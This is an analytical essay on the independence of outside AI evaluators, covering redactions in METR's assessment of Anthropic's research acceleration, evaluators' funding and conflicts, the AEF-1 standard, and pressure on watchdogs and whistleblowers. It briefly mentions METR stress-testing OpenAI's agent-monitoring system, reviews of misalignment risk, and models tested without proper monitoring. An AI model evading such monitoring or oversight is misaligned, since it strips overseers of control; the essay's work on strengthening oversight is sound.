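In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that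 both companies held to strict terms until at least 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to competitors. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But staff may speak less openly to evaluators with a colleague in the room, and barring simultaneous placements would further limit the few people with the skills to do this work.

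Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its arrangements. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. New evaluators need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

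Reuters relied on unnamed sources for its account of the negotiations, but Anthropic confirmed that it can block reports by new evaluators. Its reason is weak. A newcomer may well misread unfamiliar evidence, but a right to comment would let Anthropic point out the error and publish a reply if the evaluator disagreed. The approval right also applies to the evaluators with the least reputation to protect them in a dispute. METR has better terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR's embedded staff can publish their conclusions without a company veto.

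### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If each model helps build the next, a company's abilities could grow faster than its safeguards or anyone's oversight.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

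Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models belong in the comparison. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that either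 Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

It is even harder to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said the biggest was probably hiring. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for a training run.

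The published numbers alone are consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR also based its conclusion on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The agreement gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information.

### How to read a redacted report

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says that every redaction that mattered to its conclusions appears in the table or in a note in the text, although it found some hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. Readers can check what unredacted evidence supports each conclusion.

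Readers can still check much of the evidence for the claim that progress has roughly doubled. A statistician can examine the benchmark estimate, question the choice of models, and argue for 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The redactions therefore make the forecast harder to check than the measurement, and the forecast matters more for deciding what to do.

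A table like this can't show whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers also need to know why an evaluator agrees with a company. In May METR (2026) accepted the claim in Anthropic's February risk report that the risk from automated research was very low. But it said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. An evaluator's reasons matter more as the risks grow. In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment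 from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and METR published a review of that part of the report on 20 October.

A report can also omit evidence without redacting anything. In Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the section on automated research contained no redactions that the company asked METR to comment on. But METR found that the section relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including a survey of how staff used the model, which Anthropic only summarised. METR criticised the survey's size and framing, and found that the summary had counted one missing response as a negative answer, an error outsiders could not have found from the summary alone.

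### Trade secrets and the size of the risk

Anthropic told METR that its redactions in the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, defended them on X. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

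This is partly a safety argument. If AI is advancing too quickly, as Amodei believes, publishing instructions for speeding it up would make things worse. Anthropic had shown METR how it divided computing power between kinds of training, along with internal scores and forecasts for a future model. A competitor could use these sensitive figures to decide where to spend its own money.

But the public needs some of the same facts to judge the danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, to predict whether progress will keep accelerating, an outsider needs to know whether the bottleneck for Anthropic's researchers is computing power, good ideas or time, which a competitor would also like to know.

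But not everything that companies keep back is of this kind. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Franker wording in August would probably not have taught competitors anything about training models.

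Anthropic also had money at stake, since it was preparing for what could be the largest share offering ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). That doesn't prove that it made any cut to protect the offering, but it is a reason not to let Anthropic alone decide what evaluators may publish.

Security is a better reason for secrecy, though usually a temporary one. Describing a gap in a company's monitoring could help someone exploit it, but much less so once the company has closed the gap. On 22 October METR published the results of three weeks of stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, including several new vulnerabilities, so evaluators can evidently report security failures without waiting years.

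*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the fullest case for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, outside investigations should work like science, with enough published evidence for readers to form their own views. Companies could then learn from one another's safety practices, which are hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could help set standards, and readers could tell tough evaluators from friendly ones.

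Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material to protect intellectual property, so the disagreement with Anthropic is about how much to remove. The case for redaction seems strong for training methods and unfixed security flaws, but it is much weaker for overall estimates, how uncertain they are, and the reasons a company gives for thinking its models are safe.

### Possible remedies

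The simplest reform would be a fixed list of permitted grounds for redaction, such as training methods, unrepaired security flaws, information useful to weapon-makers, and customers' personal data. A company could remove nothing else, which would be stricter than an agreement that lets it remove any non-public information. But any list a company would sign would probably include the reason Anthropic gave in November, that the details could speed up its competitors. Someone would also still have to judge whether each redaction fitted the reason given.

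Evaluators already do a little of this with the companies' own reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026 it provided a version of a later report with five redacted passages restored, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions on criteria that included their scope and justification. These reviews give readers a second opinion on the redactions, and a company that expects one may redact less. But METR can't restore a passage, and it has to stay on good enough terms with Anthropic to be invited back.

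Time limits on redactions would help where a secret loses its value. Competitors may match a training method within months, so a company might lose little by releasing the details after a year. Readers could then check whether METR had interpreted the hidden evidence sensibly, and decide how far to trust its next redacted report. Late publication would be of little use for decisions about the models METR assessed, because Anthropic would have built their successors by then.

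An outside arbiter could settle disputes while they still mattered. American courts settle similar disputes when companies want to keep parts of their filings secret. In a copyright suit that authors brought against Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) describes "an epidemic of oversealing" by both sides. The judge first denied every pending request for secrecy, then gave the parties another chance to limit their redactions to the essentials. In the January 2026 order, the judge considered only the narrower versions and rejected anything not expressly approved.

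The case suggests that parties ask for more secrecy than they need until someone makes them justify it. In court, information is also public by default, and hiding it requires the judge's agreement, whereas Anthropic could redact METR's evidence without anyone else's agreement. An arbiter for AI evaluations would need technical knowledge, independence from competitors, and the ability to decide within days or weeks. Companies would also have to agree in advance to accept its rulings, unless a law made those rulings binding.

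Evaluators could instead give a full report to a public authority in confidence and publish a redacted one. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the November report but accepted them as a condition of getting it. He wants Congress to see the whole text and backs the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A regulator with the right powers could demand the material without the company's consent.

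The choice of authority matters because the public would have no way to notice if politicians influenced how it read a confidential report. The obvious candidate in the US is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a government testing institute. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

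Even a trustworthy authority would provide few of the benefits Cotra describes. Unlike METR, it could act on the bottleneck analysis that Anthropic redacted. But competing companies would learn nothing about Anthropic's safety practices, and outside scientists still couldn't test METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration.

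## How independent are the evaluators?

Readers of METR's redacted assessment have to trust its judgement of Anthropic, so they need to know whether anything could have made METR lenient. METR takes no fees from frontier AI companies. But evaluators like METR need these companies' permission to do their work, exchange staff with them, and get some of their funding from people invested in AI companies. Critics have documented many of these ties but have not shown that any changed a finding.

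*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for independence. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and models they use. They must also be able to repeat their tests and keep working over time, so an evaluator that publishes freely would still fall short if a company could stop its work.

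### How ties can bias a finding

Evaluators can be biased without lying. They decide which tests to run, how long to look for a problem, and whether an odd result is a warning or noise. Someone who hopes for a good result may make these decisions a little too generously without noticing. Four kinds of dependence could have this effect: money, future access, careers, and shared social circles and beliefs.

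An evaluator that earns fees from a company will want the company to hire it again. Donations can have a subtler effect, because donors tend to support groups whose approach they already like. The groups that survive may then share their donors' outlook even if no donor asks for a favour. The best evidence that funding affects findings comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the research network Cochrane, found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often when industry sponsored them. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

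An evaluator that refuses payment still needs companies to invite it back. Adan and colleagues cite an argument by Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, that researchers who rely on companies' infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even if nobody censors them. Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African projects for evaluating AI. Researchers who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing power, funding and models needed to run them, were at most partly independent. GovAI recommends that evaluators and companies agree on access rights before a review begins. This would prevent a company from restricting access after a worrying discovery, though the company could still decline to invite the evaluator back.

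Careers can also affect judgement, because evaluators and AI companies compete for the same people. A researcher who hopes to join a company has a reason not to offend it. One who has just left may share its assumptions about which risks are under control, or may have a grievance and judge it too harshly.

Friends tend to give each other the benefit of the doubt, and people with the same beliefs tend to look for the same problems. If an evaluator and a company agree that the main danger is a model escaping human control, they may test thoroughly for that and spend little time on how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager. Shared beliefs can also lead people to exaggerate a risk, since someone who has spent years worrying about catastrophe may find an ambiguous result alarming.

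### Where the money comes from

Companies still do most of the evaluation themselves. They ran 68% of the 519 evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined in 75 system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. The same outside evaluators appeared in several companies' system cards, and their funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some had received money from developers they helped evaluate. The paper's mapping of evaluators and their funders covers only what those organisations disclose.

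Transluce discloses more than most evaluators do. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had never done a paid evaluation, although its policy allows them. It refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control.

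These are large shares of an evaluator's income, and they may understate its dependence. Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for an AI company when they gave. The 32% would therefore exclude a gift from a former Anthropic employee who kept their shares, or a grant from a foundation whose money came from investing in Anthropic. Many of these donors probably own Anthropic shares, so a Transluce report that damaged Anthropic could reduce the wealth of people who provide much of Transluce's budget.

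METR refuses payment from frontier AI companies, but they can still influence it. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

METR also accepts free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when people use their models. Gyges argues that these tokens are worth millions of dollars and are a form of payment. Calling them payment seems too strong when METR uses them to test a company's own model, since it couldn't run the test without them. The description is fairer when the tokens support METR's other research, because METR would otherwise have to buy them. In their study of African projects, Adan and colleagues treat free credits as only partial control for researchers, because the company can withdraw them.

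METR's links to philanthropists are less direct. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, and Gyges reports that its main donors are investors in Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2022, and that METR has since sought donors outside this network, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. But Gyges points out that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

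Coefficient Giving also has personal links to Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, helped design Anthropic's safety policy and now works at the company. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### The Accenture partnership

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is more openly commercial. Under the plan, announced on 18 September 2026, Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead a team that attacks Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assesses their alignment and tests their safeguards. Each company expects to invest $1 billion or more in building evaluation capacity, so this money isn't a fee from Anthropic to Accenture.

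Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither existed yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Accenture therefore appears to fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on an evaluator's other significant business with the company it evaluates. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when its clients think the technology is safe.

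Accenture has some advantages over a small nonprofit. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it could easily survive losing Anthropic's business, whereas a nonprofit that specialises in testing frontier models has little to do without access to them. Accenture's staff are also less likely to belong to the small social circle around AI safety. Using both kinds of evaluator could help, because they have different reasons to go easy on Anthropic and might notice different problems.

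### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum has its own standard, AEF-1, for what counts as an independent evaluation. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, one of the evaluators that use it. Besides conflicts of interest, AEF-1 covers whether evaluators have enough access, time and computing power, and whether they control their methods and conclusions. Its main rules on conflicts are:

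- The company that provides the AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers matters such as shareholdings and whether staff on the project also work for the company or a direct competitor.

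Transluce's policy, for example, requires staff to report potential conflicts of interest when they work on evaluations meant to hold a company to account. Transluce takes people off an evaluation if they work for the company or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependent. For lesser conflicts, it may let them stay and have others check their work more closely. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers.

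The AI Evaluator Forum lists Transluce, METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio as early adopters, but says that far more work is needed to make embedded evaluation effective. AEF-1 also applies to only one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes an evaluator already has enough access to do the work, and doesn't address whether the evaluator could get that access on its own terms and keep it.

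### Bak-Coleman's two critiques

In November 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman mapped the connections among the forum's 12 member organisations, their donors and AI companies. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a member organisation, had advised OpenAI and worked for a charity associated with effective altruism. The Center for Democracy & Technology is one of the few members Bak-Coleman exempts.

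Bak-Coleman argues that a nonprofit evaluator's independence should be judged by whether a reasonable outsider would think it free from undue influence, not by the evaluator's own claim. He asks how people would feel about evaluators of BP and Shell that were funded through a charity with ties to the oil industry. METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a similar test, under which staff consider whether publishing the full details of a conflict would make a reasonable person trust an assessment materially less.

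His map shows that ties exist, but not how strong they are, and he says it is incomplete. Much of the overlap in staff is to be expected in a young, specialised field. Still, his concern is whether the public will accept these organisations as overseers, so he doesn't need to prove that a finding was biased. But if perceptions are the test, a company could discredit a tough evaluator by publicising harmless friendships.

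People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and on 3 December he published a critique of that too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies five loopholes.

The AEF-1 checklist's question about employment covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation. It leaves out anyone who recently left the company, recently finished a consulting contract with it or has a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous four years as relevant. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but METR could correctly answer "No" to the question. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his former job.

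AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but doesn't expressly bar control by a rival, which might gain from a harsh report. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded evaluator at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not rule out its work at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart-disease associations have a stricter rule for the experts who write their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a maker of a competing drug or device can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations affected by those ties.

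Bak-Coleman says the checklist would miss some close personal ties. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and then sets up an organisation to evaluate the company. Their father has invested in the company, and the father's charity funds the new organisation. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal these conflicts.

**Future access.** The imaginary evaluator also worries that the company won't invite him back if he criticises it. Disclosure can't do much about this, because nearly every evaluator that relies on a company's permission is in the same position. A contract guaranteeing several years of access, whatever the evaluator found, would help more.

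An evaluator can comply with AEF-1 without revealing that its donors have stakes in AI companies. Transluce's published percentages partly fill this gap, but they cover only gifts from companies and their current employees, not gifts from outside investors.

AEF-1 could fix most of these problems by adding questions to its checklist. A conscientious evaluator might already report a job offer or a sister's shares under the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. But checklists exist partly because people overlook their own conflicts, so specific questions would be useful. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 largely ignores existing research on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, although medical journals have dealt with similar conflicts for decades.

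### Doubts about METR

Gyges makes the harshest case against METR as a check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would have to decline the work. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit, for example, would normally have a conflict of interest. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

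The comparison with accountants is reasonable, because Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges goes too far in calling the proposal a deliberate attempt to sabotage oversight. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and METR published its disagreements, which would be unlikely if the aim were to avoid scrutiny. A more useful suggestion is for METR to have an accounting firm review its conflicts of interest and publish the results.

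Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended, but that leaves open whether he was discussing the position while it was under way. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR.

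METR's critics also object to its ties to effective altruism. Fear of catastrophe might make evaluators too harsh, while company ties, such as friendships at Anthropic, might make them too lenient. Both biases could exist in the same organisation, and they would not necessarily cancel out.

Industry self-regulation, which Curi reports the White House favours, wouldn't make evaluators more independent, because a company has a much greater interest in the result of its own evaluation than METR does. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review one another's models. Competitors have the expertise, but they also have a reason to find fault.

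### How evaluators and their supporters reply

Defenders say that few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and that most of them have worked at AI companies or know people who do. Some inside knowledge is valuable, because a former OpenAI engineer may know which records to request. But a commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, along with cybersecurity firms and big audit firms, already have much of the expertise they need. A shortage of experts also doesn't justify leaving their past jobs off a checklist. *PNAS* requires researchers to disclose recent interests but doesn't require them to give up research. Evaluators could also adopt the rule for heart-disease guidelines and let people with ties to the companies explain the evidence while others decide what it means.

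Another reply is that evaluators disclose their conflicts. METR revealed that one of its staff was in job talks with Anthropic, though the checklist had no question about it, and Bak-Coleman relied on that disclosure. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it doesn't make the finding more accurate, and readers may not know how much to discount it.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In an experiment, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't correct for it enough. The effect may be weaker for AI evaluators, who have reputations to protect, unlike the advisers in the experiment. But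 the result is still a good reason to remove people with serious conflicts instead of only disclosing those conflicts.

The best evidence of evaluators' independence is that they have published findings the companies would not have welcomed. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called that report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to block their review but removed nothing. This is evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic does. But it doesn't establish whether METR would have been harsher without its ties, or which problems it might have investigated if it had not needed to be invited back.

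### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported them to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

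Over two years, the researchers studied 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could no longer reward a favourable report. Independent technicians later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings proved accurate earned more.

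Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

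Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at plants in the new system while continuing to file false reports elsewhere. The terms of their work therefore mattered more than their personal honesty. Many AI evaluators are surely conscientious, but this finding makes that a weaker reason to trust their reports.

The reform would be harder to copy for AI.

| What changed in Gujarat | Possible equivalent for AI | Main obstacle |
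|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | An outside body chooses each company's evaluator | Few evaluators are qualified, and companies can refuse them entry |
| A fixed fee from a central fund | Companies or governments pay into a shared fund | No such fund exists yet |
| Repeat measurements by other technicians | A second evaluator repeats a sample of tests | Overall judgements of risk are hard to repeat |
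| Higher pay for accuracy | Bonuses for results that later prove correct | The truth about a rare catastrophe may stay unknown for years |

Independent payment alone may not be enough. Duflo and colleagues simultaneously changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked, so their experiment didn't measure each change's effect separately. If Anthropic paid into a shared fund but still chose Accenture, Accenture would have a reason to please it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an institution to handle both accreditation and funding, partly because companies now select their own outside assessors.

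METR differs from the old Gujarat auditors because it takes no fee and has a public reputation to protect. Accenture is more like them, since Anthropic chose it and pays it. Even so, we can't use the Gujarat figures to estimate how often an AI evaluator would mislead the public. Gujarat's auditors filed false measurements, whereas bias in an AI evaluation is more likely to affect which tests the evaluators run and how they interpret the results.

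The plants also had a reason to clean up once the auditors told the truth, because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure. More honest evaluation of AI would give the public better information, but a company could still ignore the findings.

Random assignment also wouldn't do much about friendships and shared beliefs. In Gujarat, it could send an auditor to a plant where nobody knew them. But there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so an evaluator with friends at Anthropic may well have former colleagues at OpenAI too.

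## What pressure can companies put on watchdogs and their sources?

AI companies can put pressure on people who scrutinize them by demanding a watchdog's files in a lawsuit, closing a researcher's account, or firing an employee who talks to outsiders. Each of these can also have a legitimate purpose, so people often disagree about the company's motive.

### OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas on Tyler Johnston and Nathan Calvin. In an American lawsuit, each side can use subpoenas to demand documents from people who have no part in the case. Johnston was the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. A man brought the subpoena to his home in Oklahoma on 19 August. A sheriff's deputy delivered the other to Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to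 dinner.

Elon Musk had brought the lawsuit to stop OpenAI's restructuring. In its counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of making it "his project to take down OpenAI". It suspected that he or another competitor was behind some of the nonprofits that opposed its plans. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, six of which were not involved in the suit, according to Particle News. It wanted information about their donors and any communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Musk had approached Zuckerberg earlier that year about joining a bid to buy OpenAI, which may be why the subpoenas covered Meta.

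The first reports described OpenAI's demand as limited to links with Musk and Meta, but Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #15* that it was much broader. Johnston said that OpenAI was in practice asking whom his group had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional offices and former employees. If OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he wrote, he would have answered "man I wish". Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, a bill that Encode supported and California's legislators were still debating. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

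Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding, which he said raised "legitimate questions". Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments but said it received no funding from him. Kwon also said that subpoenas are a standard way to gather evidence, that sheriffs routinely deliver them, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only suggested ways to align it with other standards (The Decoder). One suggestion was to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's Code of Practice, which Calvin thought could have exempted OpenAI from key parts of the law.

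OpenAI had a reasonable case for asking about money. If a competitor had secretly paid for the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, that could have supported OpenAI's claim that Musk was trying to damage it. The request about SB 53 is much harder to defend, because a state safety bill had no obvious bearing on Musk's dispute with OpenAI. A list of contacts is one of the most damaging things a watchdog can hand over, since former employees may stop talking to a group that can't protect their names.

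Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that he was possibly risking his career by saying "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but warned against turning OpenAI into "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, accused the company of dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work.

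Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk did not fund it. Under federal court rules, a recipient can object to a subpoena in writing, and the other side must then ask a judge to enforce it. On 10 October, after SB 53 had become law, Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had "not said anything since". A subpoena can do harm even if the recipient hands over nothing. Johnston said the subpoena had already hurt The Midas Project, because insurers had seen news coverage of the dispute and refused to cover the group.

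### How unequal are the two sides?

Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. A company of that size can run several lawsuits at once without slowing its other work. If Johnston spends a day with a lawyer, nobody at The Midas Project checks safety policies that day.

Companies also have far more money for politics than watchdogs do. Federal disclosures show that in 2024 Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.76 million, up from $260,000 the year before. Leading the Future, the political fund that OpenAI's president had promised to support, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Encode's staff would have had to talk to legislators, answer reporters and respond to a subpoena in the same few weeks.

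The funding gap varies between groups. The Future of Life Institute, for example, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from a single donor in 2021. AI companies also don't all lobby for the same thing. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. But a watchdog that relied on such money would depend on one AI company to protect it from another.

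### What employees risk

Watchdogs rely on employees to learn about decisions that companies never publish. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI in October 2026. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

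A company can discourage such disclosures by contract. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake. The news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to staff shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the reversal, since the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

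A few weeks later, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published the "right to warn" letter. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks, to encourage open criticism internally, and to give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that employees should still protect trade secrets. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

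### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it.

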